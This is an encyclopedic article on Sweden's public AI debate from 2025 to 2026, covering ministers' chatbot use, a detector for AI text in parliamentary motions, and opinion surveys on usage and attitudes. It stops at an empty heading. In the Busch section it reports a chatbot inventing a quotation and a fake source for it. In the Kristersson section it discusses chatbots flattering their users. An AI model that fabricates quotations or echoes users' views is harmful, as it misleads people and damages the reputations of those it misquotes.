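# The Swedish public debate on AI, from Ulf Kristersson's ChatGPT remarks to the new government of December 2026

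## August 2025 and the prime minister's use of ChatGPT

The Swedish public debate on artificial intelligence (AI) is about how people, companies and politicians should use the technology, how it will affect jobs, and how dangerous it may become. One of its best-known episodes began in August 2025, when Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said that he put political questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

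Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, has 349 seats and eight parties. Kristersson leads the Moderates, a centre-right party, and formed a government with the Christian Democrats and the Liberals after the 2022 election. The three lacked a majority and relied on the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party that supported them without taking ministerial posts. The Social Democrats, the Left, the Greens and the Centre made up the opposition. Kristersson lost his majority in September 2026 but returned as prime minister that November.

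Swedish newspapers publish two kinds of opinion separately from their news. The paper's own writers argue its declared political line on the editorial page, and outsiders publish articles under their own names on the debate page. Aftonbladet, a tabloid, calls its editorial page independent social democratic and prints that label with columns such as Lindberg's *Hooray, for a Sweden where the trains can run on time* (2023). Dagens Nyheter's editorial page is independent liberal, and Expressen's is liberal. Dagens industri is the country's business daily.

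### The interview

According to Danh's *AI in government?* (2025), Dagens industri published its interview with Kristersson on 3 August. He said that he used ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, "quite often", if only for a second opinion. He gave examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min, 2025) reported that Kristersson's colleagues also used AI in their everyday work. Danh adds that Kristersson wanted AI to help the national administration work through very large amounts of data.

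Kristersson's remarks, which were reported around the world, are only a few sentences long, and much of the dispute was about what they leave open. He does not name any decision that a chatbot influenced, mention uploading documents, describe how he checks the answers, or say that chatbots replace anyone's advice. Calling their answers a second opinion implies that he already has a first. Some of the coverage went further than he did. Danh's headline described him as turning to ChatGPT "for decisions", and Min wrote of a second opinion on how to run the country.

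When Aftonbladet asked Kristersson's office about security, his press secretary, Tom Samuelsson, replied that no security-sensitive information ended up in the chatbots and that the prime minister used them "more as a sounding board".

### Secrets, errors and votes

Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, had warned in Aftonbladet against entering sensitive information, and the business news site MaltaCEOs repeated the warning for foreign readers. OpenAI's servers are in the United States, and Min reports that experts worry sensitive state information could be used to train later versions of ChatGPT. Samuelsson's assurance answers this worry if it is true and the prime minister correctly judges what is sensitive.

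Jakob Ohlsson, a consultant and AI enthusiast, called Kristersson's approach amateurish in Expressen. PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'* quotes his article at some length. Ohlsson argued that keeping secrets out of the chat window is not enough, because "a competent analyst can piece together the government's strategic thinking from small clues". Kristersson's own example supports his argument, since asking a chatbot whether "we" should think the complete opposite requires telling it what "we" think. A few months of such questions would show which positions the prime minister doubted, and when, even if none of them contained anything classified.

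Ohlsson also objected that the clues would be held by American technology companies, in a country whose political future he considered far from predictable. This objection applies to ChatGPT but much less to Le Chat, because its maker is French and works under European Union law.

Other critics doubted that ChatGPT's answers were reliable. Chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They can produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, errors that researchers call hallucinations. Signe Krantz, a writer and lecturer, wrote in Aftonbladet that Kristersson had "fallen for the oligarchs' AI psychosis". She argued that chatbots give users the answers they seem to want, and asked why he went to "random number generators" when he had a large and well-paid staff of experts.

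This is a bigger problem when Kristersson asks "What have others done?" than when he asks "Should we think the complete opposite?" The first is a request for facts, and a chatbot can get them wrong in ways that a busy reader will miss. A civil servant would have to check the answer, which takes up much of the time saved. Krantz wrote that correcting an AI's mistakes can take an expert longer than doing the job from scratch. The second is a request for arguments, which Kristersson can judge himself, wherever they come from.

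For that second use, flattery is a worse problem than error. A patient asks another doctor because that doctor has no stake in the first diagnosis, but a chatbot that leans towards its user repeats the user's opinion in better words. Asking for the opposite view is a sensible guard, although the chatbot will then argue for it whether or not a good argument exists. Krantz's question about the experts is weaker because it assumes that Kristersson consulted chatbots instead of his staff, which he had not said.

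The remark people remembered, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT", came from Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University. Jacobs, in *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots for insight*, reports that she said it to Dagens Nyheter; PC Gamer credits Dagens industri, probably by confusion with the original interview. On its own the remark is about democracy, but it followed a complaint about trust. Dignum said that the more Kristersson relied on AI for simple things, the greater the risk that he would become overconfident in it, and that the public must demand guaranteed reliability. She called this a slippery slope, a prediction about his habits that the interview can neither confirm nor refute.

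Critics soon used the line in its democratic sense as well. It is not a very strong objection to what Kristersson had described, because Swedes do not vote for the prime minister's advisers or press secretary either. He answers to the Riksdag for his decisions no matter whom he has consulted, and it can remove him with a vote of no confidence. But a chatbot is harder to scrutinize than an adviser. Reporters can find out who advises a prime minister, look up that person's past and interests, and call them. They had no comparable way to learn how Kristersson phrased his questions or what answers he received.

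In *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, Tavares (2025) used the episode to make a narrower complaint. He wrote that voters expect leaders to weigh evidence and make the judgment themselves, and that general-purpose consumer chatbots are the wrong tools for government. Kristersson could accept the first point without changing anything he does. The second is harder for him to accept because it rules out the products he named while still allowing the state to use other AI.

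### The case for the prime minister

Tobias Wikström defended Kristersson in an editorial in Dagens industri, the newspaper that had interviewed the prime minister. He wrote that Kristersson "is absolutely right about AI technology" and of course understood that one cannot trust answers found online, whether or not AI made them. Andy Chalk of PC Gamer wondered why anyone would then bother asking. But people get useful ideas from sources they would never cite, and a worthless suggestion wastes only a minute. Wikström's defence therefore works rather well for brainstorming. It works for the question "What have others done?" only if somebody checks the answer afterwards, and Wikström had no evidence for trusting the prime minister's good sense on that point.

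Even Ohlsson thought it good that the prime minister was curious about new technology. His curiosity also suited government policy. *Sveriges AI-strategi*, the government's national AI strategy, which Kristersson signed with Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, states the ambition that Sweden should be the best in the world at using AI in the public sector. A prime minister who wants that from his officials has some reason to know what the tools are like. He was also not unusual in using a chatbot. *AI blir vardag* (Weissenbilder, Wessman and Bergström, 2026) found that a majority in Sweden had used one privately during the past year.

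In 2024 Olle Thorell, a member of parliament for the opposition Social Democrats, used ChatGPT to produce 180 written questions to ministers. Ministers must answer such questions within a set time, and his critics complained that he was overloading their staff. They objected to the number of questions rather than to any influence ChatGPT might have had on his politics. ChatGPT had greatly reduced his work without reducing the ministries' work.

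### A quotation nobody had said

Less than two weeks after the interview, Deputy Prime Minister Ebba Busch, who leads the Christian Democrats, had to apologise over a speech she had given on 27 June at Almedalen, the annual political festival on the island of Gotland. In one passage she listed quotations from Swedish feminists who, she said, portrayed men as violent or dangerous. She attributed one of them to Elina Pahnke, a left-wing journalist: "Men's power is not an abstraction - it is concrete, and it crushes lives".

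Pahnke wrote in Aftonbladet on 14 August that she could not remember the sentence attributed to her and had found no trace of it. She had asked the Christian Democrats where they got it. According to The Local's *Sweden's Deputy PM admits to using fake AI quote in landmark speech* (2025), Busch admitted on Facebook that evening that an AI tool had made it up. Busch apologised to Pahnke and to everyone who had listened, though she wrote that Pahnke had not said it "verbatim".

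Busch wrote in her post that her team had asked the AI tool where the quotation came from. It cited a deleted tweet, with a supposed number of likes and retweets, and a 2017 article in the magazine Arbetet. Busch called it a completely new situation to receive a direct source that turned out to be untrue, but it was familiar to anyone who knew how these systems worked. A model that can generate a plausible quotation can generate a plausible source for it by the same process, so asking it again is not an independent check. Nobody can look up a deleted tweet, but someone could have searched for the magazine article.

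Pahnke noticed that the sentence resembled one by her Aftonbladet colleague Tone Schunnesson, who had published a text five years earlier under the headline "Misogyny is not abstraction - it kills women". The error may have come about when a real phrase was altered and attributed to another writer with similar views, though the likeness does not prove this.

The OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, includes Swedish coverage in which a senior figure at Aftonbladet demanded that the Christian Democrats publish their prompt, the instruction they had typed in. The demand was reasonable because the party would be more to blame if it had asked for something a feminist might say about men than if it had asked for what Pahnke had written about them.

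Niels Paarup-Pedersen, the Centre Party's education spokesperson, called it "totally absurd" that both the prime minister and his deputy were using AI to supply the facts behind speeches and policy. Busch did use AI this way, but Kristersson did so at most when he asked what others had done.

The two uses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion knows where it came from and can judge the reasoning on its merits. A quotation is a factual claim about somebody else, and it has value only if that person said it. When Busch read hers out, her listeners could not know that a machine had produced it, and the reputation at stake was Pahnke's. Good judgment, which offers some protection against a poor argument, offers almost no protection against a believable invented quotation. Pahnke herself conceded that this one was "by no means a stupid quote",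 so only looking for the original would have exposed it.

The Moderates had a smaller embarrassment in 2025 over a tool on the party's website, which was meant to recruit support before the 2026 election. It generated videos of Kristersson holding up a message with any name the user chose. The broadcaster TV4 noticed that the tool had no filter and used it to make a video with the headline "Sweden needs Adolf Hitler", as described in 404 Media's *Swedish Prime Minister Pulls AI Campaign Tool*. TV4 also tried the names of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin and the Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik. The party took the tool down. The problem arose because the party had not anticipated what users would type, not because a model had hallucinated.

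### AI text in Riksdag motions

The public learned that Kristersson and Busch had used AI because they, or someone they had misquoted, spoke up. A year later, researchers tried to measure politicians' undisclosed use of AI. On 9 September 2026, days before the election, Lund reported in *Var tionde motion i riksdagen innehöll AI-text* (2026) that nearly one in ten Riksdag motions, which are proposals from members of parliament, contained AI text and that no politician had disclosed it. The article appeared in Arbetsvärlden, a magazine about working life published by the union confederation TCO.

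The research behind it is Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues' *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and Edinburgh Napier University. The researchers took 1,400 Swedish motions from before ChatGPT, had Google's Gemini summarise each one, and then had it write a new motion from each summary. This gave them pairs of texts on the same subject, one written by people and one by a machine, to train a detector on.

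The detector is simple enough to inspect. It gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The weight starts at (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀), where c₁ is how often the word or pair occurs in the AI texts and c₀ is how often it occurs in the human ones, so a word that only Gemini used starts at +1 and one that only the politicians used starts at −1. Training then adjusts the weights. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights of its words and pairs, plus a constant, and labels the text as AI if the total is zero or more. No single word decides the result, and longer texts are easier to classify because they provide more evidence.

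Suvanto and colleagues ran the detector on whole motions and then on individual paragraphs. In the paragraph test, they skipped very short paragraphs and those whose totals were too close to zero to classify confidently.

| Riksdag session | Whole motion classified as AI text | At least one paragraph classified as AI text |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
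| 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2025–26 (to 13 April) | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The top row also gives an estimate of the detector's false alarm rate. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so practically everything flagged in 2021–22 is a false alarm: a single motion in the whole-text test and about one motion in a hundred in the paragraph test. Most motions come in during the autumn, so many of the hits for 2022–23 are probably false alarms too. Subtracting one or two percentage points for such errors still leaves the latest figure at around eight per cent. In a separate test on paragraphs of known origin, before the researchers added the confidence threshold, the Swedish detector classified 97.2 per cent correctly and wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of the human-written ones.

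It is harder to estimate how often the detector misses AI-written text. The AI text used to train the Swedish detector came only from Gemini, and members of parliament may prefer other models. The detector may also miss drafts that a politician has thoroughly reworked. In a test with one English sample, swapping in synonyms did not get the passage past the detector, but asking Gemini to make it sound more human just barely did.

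"One motion in ten", however, describes the latest session, not the whole period from 2022 to 2026 as Lund's opening says, and she gives the figure as 9.6 per cent where the researchers have 9.4. The researchers excluded motions shorter than 2,000 characters, which removed more than half of the Swedish files from 2021 onwards, so the result covers only longer motions. They also counted any motion with at least one flagged paragraph. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, gives the figure as about 300 motions written with the help of chatbots. By the whole-text test, AI wrote or heavily edited a substantial part of closer to 200. The release also states that the researchers found no significant differences between the parties, so no party could make much use of the finding in the last week of the campaign.

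To check whether politicians disclosed using AI, the researchers searched the motions for words such as "chatgpt", "copilot" and "gemini" and read every hit. None of the Swedish or British motions contained a statement that its author had used AI. In its headline, Lund presented this as zero politicians saying that they use AI. That is a different claim, because nobody had asked the politicians and the search covered only the text of the motions.

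No binding rule required such a statement. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of parliaments, recommends that parliaments label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used, but its guidelines are voluntary. Transparency rules under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after the motions in the study. Minerva Suvanto, the lead author, called the law rather vague and noted that it exempts AI used solely for editing. She worried that AI prose is often so polished that the politicians who sign it may not notice the mistakes.

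Swedish politics does have an example of the kind of label she was missing. The English edition of the report by Sweden's AI Commission (2024) opens with a note in which the translator explains that AI and machine translation produced the nearly 70,000 words in a few days instead of several weeks, with "fairly minimal human post-editing". The government had appointed the commission in December 2023 to propose ways of strengthening AI in the country.

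## What surveys of 2025 and 2026 say about AI use and attitudes

AI users became a majority in Sweden at about the time Kristersson spoke of using AI himself. Just over six in ten Swedes used AI in 2026, up from four in ten the year before, according to Realtid's *Svenskarnas AI-användning ökar* (2026). The figures come from "Svenskarna och internet" ("The Swedes and the internet"), a recurring survey by the Swedish Internet Foundation (Internetstiftelsen), the non-profit that runs the .se domain. Use grew most among people born in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and women caught up with men.

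The foundation published these results in late September 2026, but according to Aktuellt i Politiken's *Stor ökning av svenskarnas användning av AI*, respondents answered at the beginning of the year. The earlier figure dates from January 2025, so the rise of some twenty points took about twelve months, and the share is probably higher by now. For Internetstiftelsen's *Svenskarna och internet 2025* (2025), which gives AI more than a third of its 263 pages, the polling company Novus questioned its randomly recruited panel. The main study had 3,362 participants, 60 per cent of those invited, and the results were weighted by sex, age, education and region. The foundation warns that its surveys miss people who do not speak Swedish and people too ill to answer.

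### Who uses it

SOM-institutet's *Svensk AI-opinion 2023* (2026) has the most detailed breakdown by group. SOM-institutet, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg, mails questionnaires every year to a random sample of people aged 16 and over, who can also answer online. The latest round ran from 15 September to 30 December 2025 and had a response rate of 52 per cent. About 1,700 people answered the AI questions, so the margin of error for the whole group is two to three percentage points.

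Of these, 58 per cent had used a chatbot privately in the past twelve months. The share was 88 per cent among people aged 16 to 29 and 22 per cent among those aged 65 and over. It was 71 per cent among people with at least three years of higher education and 28 per cent among those with only compulsory schooling. Age explains part of that gap, since older Swedes have less schooling on average. The difference between women (56 per cent) and men (59 per cent) was too small to show that the two groups differ. Among the 118 students who answered, 83 per cent had used a chatbot for their studies.

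The 58 per cent figure is probably a little low, because young people return the questionnaire less often than others and SOM-institutet does not weight its results to correct for this.

The National Institute of Economic Research (Konjunkturinstitutet), a government agency that forecasts the economy, surveyed people about their AI use in February 2026 at the request of the European Commission. Its *Hushållens AI-användning* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of people aged 18 to 84 used AI in their work, 43 per cent used it for personal tasks, and 43 per cent did not use it at all. Another 3 per cent did not know or would not say. These figures imply that about 54 per cent used AI somewhere and roughly 21 per cent used it both at work and privately. Age differences were again wide, with 75 per cent of those aged 65 to 84 using no AI, against 29 per cent of those aged 35 to 49.

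Statistics Sweden (SCB), the government's statistical agency, reports a much lower figure. Its *ICT usage in households and by individuals* found that in 2025, 37 per cent of people aged 16 and over used generative AI tools, which produce text, images, sound or code on request (SCB 2025). SCB surveyed a sample of the population that spring, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, paid part of the cost.

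The highest figure comes from *Svenska folket och AI 2026* (2026) by the analysis firm Insight Intelligence, which has followed Swedish attitudes to AI since 2018. In it, 70 per cent of respondents said they used AI at least weekly, 14 points more than a year earlier. The polling company Verian interviewed 1,000 people aged 16 to 70 in September 2026 through a randomly recruited web panel.

| Survey | Answers from | Ages | What counts as use | Share |
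|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internetstiftelsen | January 2025 | 18 and over | Using AI | About 40% |
| SCB | Spring 2025 | 16 and over | Using generative AI tools | 37% |
| SOM-institutet | September–December 2025 | 16 and over | Using a chatbot privately, at least once in a year | 58% |
| Konjunkturinstitutet | February 2026 | 18 to 84 | Using AI at work or for personal tasks | About 54% |
| Internetstiftelsen, reported by Realtid | Early 2026 | Adults | Using AI | Just over 60% |
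| Insight Intelligence | September 2026 | 16 to 70 | Using AI in everyday life, at least weekly | 70% |

### Why the figures differ

Two government agencies reported different figures, 54 per cent from Konjunkturinstitutet and 37 per cent from SCB, and a debater could quote either as "the share of Swedes who use AI".

Timing alone could explain the 17-point gap between the two surveys. They were conducted most of a year apart, and the Internet Foundation's figure rose by about twenty points over roughly the same period. The similarity between the foundation's four in ten from January 2025 and SCB's 37 per cent from that spring also supports this explanation, although the two used different samples.

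The age ranges matter very little. Konjunkturinstitutet left out everyone over 84. If they make up 3 per cent of adults and none of them uses AI, including them would lower the 54 per cent to about 52. SCB also counted 16- and 17-year-olds, who probably use AI more than most people and so raise its figure.

The effect of question wording is harder to judge. Konjunkturinstitutet asked about "AI technologies" and named five products, including ChatGPT and Copilot, which may have reminded people of tools they had not thought of as AI. SOM-institutet made a similar change in 2025 by adding ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples to its question about private use. The share who had used a chatbot then rose from 32 to 58 per cent in a year. Weissenbilder and colleagues, who analysed the answers, think the clarification probably explains part of the rise. Nobody can say how much, because all respondents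 got the new wording.

The figures also depend on how much use makes someone a user. SOM-institutet counts a person who tried ChatGPT once last winter as a user. Its figure of 58 per cent would fall to 47 if it counted only people who use a chatbot privately at least once a month, and to 34 if it counted only those who do so at least once a week. Konjunkturinstitutet asked whether people use AI, and somebody who tried it once may well answer no. That would explain why its figure is lower than SOM-institutet's, even though it asked later and use was rising.

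Konjunkturinstitutet does not state how many people answered or how it chose them, so its margin of error is unknown. The date is the only one of these causes that other surveys show to be large enough to explain the gap. Wording and sampling may have added to the gap or hidden some of it. Testing this would require putting both questions to the same kind of sample in the same month.

The 70 per cent from Insight Intelligence measures something broader. In its 2018 survey, four years before ChatGPT, 35 per cent already said they used AI weekly, and they can hardly have meant today's kind of chatbot. The interviewers define AI only after people have answered the question about use, so each person decides what to count. The share who did not know how often they used AI fell from a third in 2018 to 3 per cent in 2026, so some of the growth in reported use since 2018 must come from people noticing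 AI they were already using.

### At work

Published figures for AI use at work, which range from 32 to 56 per cent, also need careful reading. The highest comes from the 2026 edition of "Svenskarna och internet" and is double the previous year's, according to *En dubblering av anställda som använder AI på jobbet* (Lund, 2026). Her headline refers to employees, while Konjunkturinstitutet's 32 per cent and the 36 per cent in SOM-institutet's survey are shares of all respondents, including pensioners. If about six adults in ten have a job, 56 per cent of employees is about a third of all adults, which is close to the other two figures.

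Chatbot use at work varies widely between occupations. In SOM-institutet's survey, 57 per cent of people in IT, engineering and logistics had used a chatbot at work, compared with 25 per cent in health care and 9 per cent in manufacturing and transport. The share was 24 per cent among members of LO, the confederation of blue-collar unions, and 56 per cent among members of Saco, which organises graduates.

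Employers have not quite kept up. According to Lund, one in three people does not know whether AI is allowed at work. In Insight Intelligence's survey, a majority said their employer provided AI tools, but 53 per cent said their employer offered no training in them.

Most people who use AI at work think it helps. In Konjunkturinstitutet's survey, 84 per cent of them said they finished tasks faster and 73 per cent said the quality of their work improved. Among those who saved time, the median saving was five hours a month, and a few very large answers raised the average to seven and a half. These figures are people's own estimates and do not measure whether their employers got more done. However, 38 per cent said that AI had not made their workload more manageable.

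### More use and less enthusiasm

Using AI has not made Swedes more positive about it. In September 2026, 38 per cent were negative about how it affects them as private individuals, the highest share since Insight Intelligence began asking. A year earlier, 39 per cent were positive, according to Insight Intelligence's *Svenska folket och AI 2025* (2025). That was a smaller share than in any year from 2018 to 2022 but slightly larger than in 2023 and 2024.

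The firm's partners on both reports were Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services; SKR, the association of Sweden's municipalities and regions; and Bonus Copyright Access, which licenses the copying of authors' work. The agency network eSam took part in 2025 and the telecoms regulator PTS in 2026. The partners' interests in AI differ a good deal, and Amazon Web Services had no obvious reason to favour a finding that a record number of customers were unhappy.

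Insight Intelligence found that people use AI more, feel that they know more about it and trust its answers more, yet are more negative about it. The firm calls this a paradox, but a person can rely on a chatbot at the office and still dislike what AI does to news, schools or customer service. The share who prefer culture and entertainment made by humans has risen by 18 percentage points in two years, and acceptance of AI in policing, public transport and care has fallen. Lukas Berg, the firm's chief executive, points to the media, which he says now write about AI mostly in connection with the economy, fraud, security and law. He may be right, but the survey did not test this explanation.

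In SOM-institutet's survey, 25 per cent of Swedes were pessimistic about AI's effect on them personally and 38 per cent about its effect on society. Many had no firm opinion, with 46 and 37 per cent respectively choosing "neither". The think tank Futurion also found that many expect AI to make crime, unemployment, disinformation and trust in democracy worse. Health care was the only area where people saw more opportunities than risks. In June, three months before the election, Regen (2026) reported those results in *AI kommer göra nästan allt värre*.

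Weissenbilder and colleagues found that 40 per cent of people clearly on the right were optimistic about what AI would mean for them, compared with 25 per cent of people clearly on the left. But Sweden Democrat supporters do not fit that pattern. The table gives the percentage of each party's supporters who called a statement wholly or partly right.

| Party supported | AI is a greater risk than opportunity for society | AI is a threat to humanity | AI will create more jobs than it removes |
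|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 73 | 59 | 18 |
| Social Democrats | 66 | 55 | 26 |
| Greens | 58 | 50 | 20 |
| Centre | 48 | 45 | 32 |
| Liberals | 44 | 51 | 25 |
| Christian Democrats | 43 | 54 | 24 |
| Moderates | 54 | 46 | 30 |
| Sweden Democrats | 70 | 65 | 27 |
| Everyone | 62 | 54 | 26 |

Fewer than a hundred supporters of the Greens, the Centre, the Liberals and the Christian Democrats answered, so their figures could easily be off by ten points or more. Supporters of Kristersson's party, the Moderates, are among the least worried in the country, while supporters of the Sweden Democrats, who kept him in office, are among the most worried. The gap between these two groups is too large to be chance.

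### Fakes and the election

In autumn 2025, before the election, 88 per cent of respondents to SOM-institutet's survey found it worrying that false information generated with AI might affect democratic elections, and 54 per cent found it very worrying, up from 49 per cent the year before. Weissenbilder and colleagues note that only two of the year's other worries had a larger share of very worried people. Women, older people and people on the left worried more than others. But the researchers' model, which also included education, income and chatbot use, explained only 6 per cent of the variation, so these traits are poor predictors of how worried any one person is.

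In the Internet Foundation's April 2026 special edition of *Svenskarna och internet* (2026), 88 per cent of respondents expected somebody to use AI to make fake images or videos to influence the election result, according to The Local's *Nine in ten Swedes believe AI generated fake images will influence election* (2026). The earlier 88 per cent figure came from a different question. The foundation's survey was answered by 2,417 members of the Novus panel aged 18 and over, 57 per cent of those invited, and the results were also weighted by how people had voted in 2022.

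The Local's headline goes further than that answer, because people can expect somebody to try without believing that they will succeed. Neither belief is evidence that a fake changed any votes, and the respondents answered months before the election. Finding such evidence would take a study of who saw a particular fake, who believed it, and whether they then voted differently from similar people who had not seen it. Weissenbilder and colleagues mention a real case from 2025, when "Agenda", a current affairs programme on the public broadcaster SVT, published a clip that turned out to be AI-generated. The case shows that a fake can get past professional editors, but not whether it affected any votes.

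About four in ten told the foundation that they found it hard to tell whether a political post on social media was made with AI. In SOM-institutet's survey, 39 per cent thought themselves good at telling AI-generated disinformation from real news, up from 23 per cent in 2023, but only 8 per cent thought that other people in Sweden were good at it. This looks like the same tendency that leads most drivers to rate themselves above average. Nobody tested whether the confident respondents could tell the difference.

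The foundation also asked how AI would affect people's understanding of their political opponents. More than 40 per cent thought that it would reduce understanding by giving answers that confirm existing opinions, and 7 per cent that it would increase understanding by opening up new ways of thinking. Each option combined an outcome with a reason, so people who expected less understanding for another reason, such as fake videos, had no good answer to choose. Still, the gap between the two figures is too wide for the wording to explain all of it.

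### Jobs

Most Swedes expect AI to eliminate jobs, though usually not their own. Only 26 per cent of respondents to SOM-institutet's survey thought that AI would create more jobs than it removes, down from 33 per cent in 2023. Yet 85 per cent believed that people rather than robots or AI would mainly do jobs like theirs over the next ten years. In administration and customer service, 29 per cent expected machines to take over, compared with 4 per cent in education.

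These answers can be reconciled. A job can still be done by humans when half as many are employed to do it, and someone who expects that would truthfully give the reassuring answer about their own work. About a third of respondents were also 65 or older, and most of them will have retired before AI could replace them.

Konjunkturinstitutet asked more directly about fear of job loss. Among people who already used AI at work, 18 per cent were afraid of losing their job or becoming redundant because of AI, but only 3 per cent were very afraid. It did not ask people who do not use AI at work, such as a translator who refuses to or a clerk whose employer has not bought the tools yet. There seems to be no recent Swedish figure for the share of all employees who fear losing their jobs because of AI. These surveys also do not measure exposure, the degree to which AI could do or change the tasks in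 a job, which economists estimate by other means.

### A threat to humanity?

The best Swedish survey question on catastrophic risk is a blunt one from SOM-institutet, which asks people to judge the statement "AI is a threat to humanity". In 2025, 54 per cent called it right, but only 13 per cent called it wholly right, while 41 per cent chose "partly right". The total had been 53 per cent in 2023 and 57 per cent in 2024, so it hardly changed while chatbot use doubled.

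It is difficult to know what those 41 per cent meant, since different respondents may have been thinking of extinction, propaganda or children who never learn to write. (In the same survey, 83 per cent agreed at least partly that AI will harm people's reading and writing.) The question also had no middle option. When SOM-institutet offered one in a question about AI's effect on society, more than a third chose it, so some of the "partly right" answers probably come from people who have not made up their minds.

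Berg writes in the preface to Insight Intelligence's 2026 report that worry about AI warfare and superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in practically every field) has returned after several calmer years. His interviews took place about eleven months after most of SOM-institutet's answers came in, so he and the SOM-institutet results may both be right. But people can worry about something without thinking it likely.

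No Swedish survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have included questions about how probable people think an AI catastrophe is, how soon it might come, or whether Sweden should support a pause in developing the most powerful systems. Anyone who claimed in the 2026 campaign that voters shared their position on a pause apparently had no survey evidence for it.

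## Jobs, taxes and training in the 2026 election year

AI was a minor subject in the 2026 election campaign, but Ekot, the news service of Swedish public radio, gave it three Saturday programmes in August and September. The first dealt with democracy and the second with the economy and jobs. In the last, on 5 September, all eight Riksdag parties debated in the studio, and the presenter, Erika Mårtensson, twice asked for a show of hands. Heath, who took part in the series, described it in *Då är loppet redan kört* (2026). He had brought a question for the parties to the first programme, but nobody asked them it in the debate.

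In the jobs programme, Mårtensson played a clip of Elon Musk describing the world in ten years as a time of fantastic abundance. Markus Furendal, a political scientist at Stockholm University, replied that people from before industrialisation would say we already live in abundance, but that it took many decades, with children working in factories, before that prosperity reached everyone. Even if Musk is right about how much AI will produce, his prediction doesn't address who will get it or when. While Furendal's point is about the decades of transition, Aino Bunge, a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, takes a calmer view of the long run. She says in *Hur kan AI påverka ekonomin och penningpolitiken* that new technology destroys some jobs and creates others, and that employment stays stable over time.

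### What "70 per cent exposed" means

Moa Tivell of AI Sweden, the national centre for artificial intelligence, said that about 70 per cent of Swedish jobs are highly exposed to AI, but that these jobs will not necessarily disappear.

Her figure probably comes from the International Monetary Fund, which published the same one that month. *Labor Market Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Tang 2026) used an index of how much AI's capabilities overlap with the abilities each occupation requires. An occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median of all occupations, so about half are highly exposed however capable AI is. The 70 per cent means that Swedes are concentrated in the upper half, which includes most professional and office work, not that AI can do 70 per cent of their work.

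Tang also estimated that AI would mostly complement workers in about 70 per cent of the exposed jobs. That puts roughly half the workforce in jobs where AI should help, a fifth in jobs where it may replace people, and the rest in jobs it affects less directly.

Similar figures that measured different things were already in circulation. *En arbetsmarknad i rörelse* (2025), from Arbetsmarknadens AI-råd, a council that brings together AI Sweden, unions and employer organisations, estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of tasks in the service sector were exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do at least part of each task. Joyce (2026), in *Tre år med AI*, cites studies in which two in three Swedish jobs have high or medium exposure. None of these figures is a forecast of job losses.

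### The tax base

Oskar Nordström Skans, an economist at Uppsala University, explained in the same programme how the welfare state could run short of money in a growing economy. Sweden taxes labour because capital can move. Productivity gains will come first in private firms, while preschools and schools will still depend on human labour. Tax revenue may therefore fall as the need for it grows.

His description of the tax system is the best-supported part of his argument. Patrick Joyce, chief economist at the service-sector employers' organisation Almega, also writes that Sweden taxes labour more than capital, and he thinks this encourages firms to automate.

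Arbetsmarknadens AI-råd found that private firms were adopting AI faster than the public sector. Only 21 per cent of municipalities have a formal AI plan, according to *AI utvecklas i rekordfart*, a debate article by three researchers published in Dagens Arena in October 2026. Municipalities run most schools and elderly care, and they use AI mainly for documentation and support work. Yet Tang estimated that AI could make close to two-thirds of public employees more productive, compared with less than 40 per cent of private ones. The public sector may have more to gain from AI but be slower to use it. Tang's estimate fits fairly well with Nordström Skans's claim about schools, because a teacher whom AI complements is still employed. Any claim about how long schools will need as many staff as they do today is a forecast.

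So is his conclusion. For revenue to fall, AI must also substantially reduce the total that firms pay in wages, whereas higher productivity has usually raised wages and the revenue from taxing them.

In a hypothetical country, private firms pay 700 billion kronor in wages and make 300 billion in profits. The state taxes wages at 40 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, and spends the resulting 340 billion on schools and care. AI then raises private output by a tenth, while an ageing population raises the cost of schools and care to 360 billion.

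| Invented example, billion kronor | Wages | Profits | Tax revenue | Schools and care | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 700 | 300 | 340 | 340 | 0 |
| Workers get the whole gain | 800 | 300 | 380 | 360 | +20 |
| Owners get the whole gain | 700 | 400 | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| Firms also cut their payrolls | 550 | 550 | 330 | 360 | −30 |

Revenue rises even if the owners get the whole gain. It drops below the original 340 billion only if total wages fall below 600 billion, a seventh less than before. The example leaves out taxes on consumption, which would recover some of the profits when the owners spend them. It also leaves out public-sector pay. If private wages rose as in the second row, schools would have to pay more to keep their teachers, and that could use up the surplus.

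Saco's *Mitt i skiftet* cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 per cent a year to productivity growth over the next decade. At that rate, the invented ten per cent would take more than a century to reach. But Acemoglu made his estimate before today's AI agents, and it may prove much too low.

### The parties' answers

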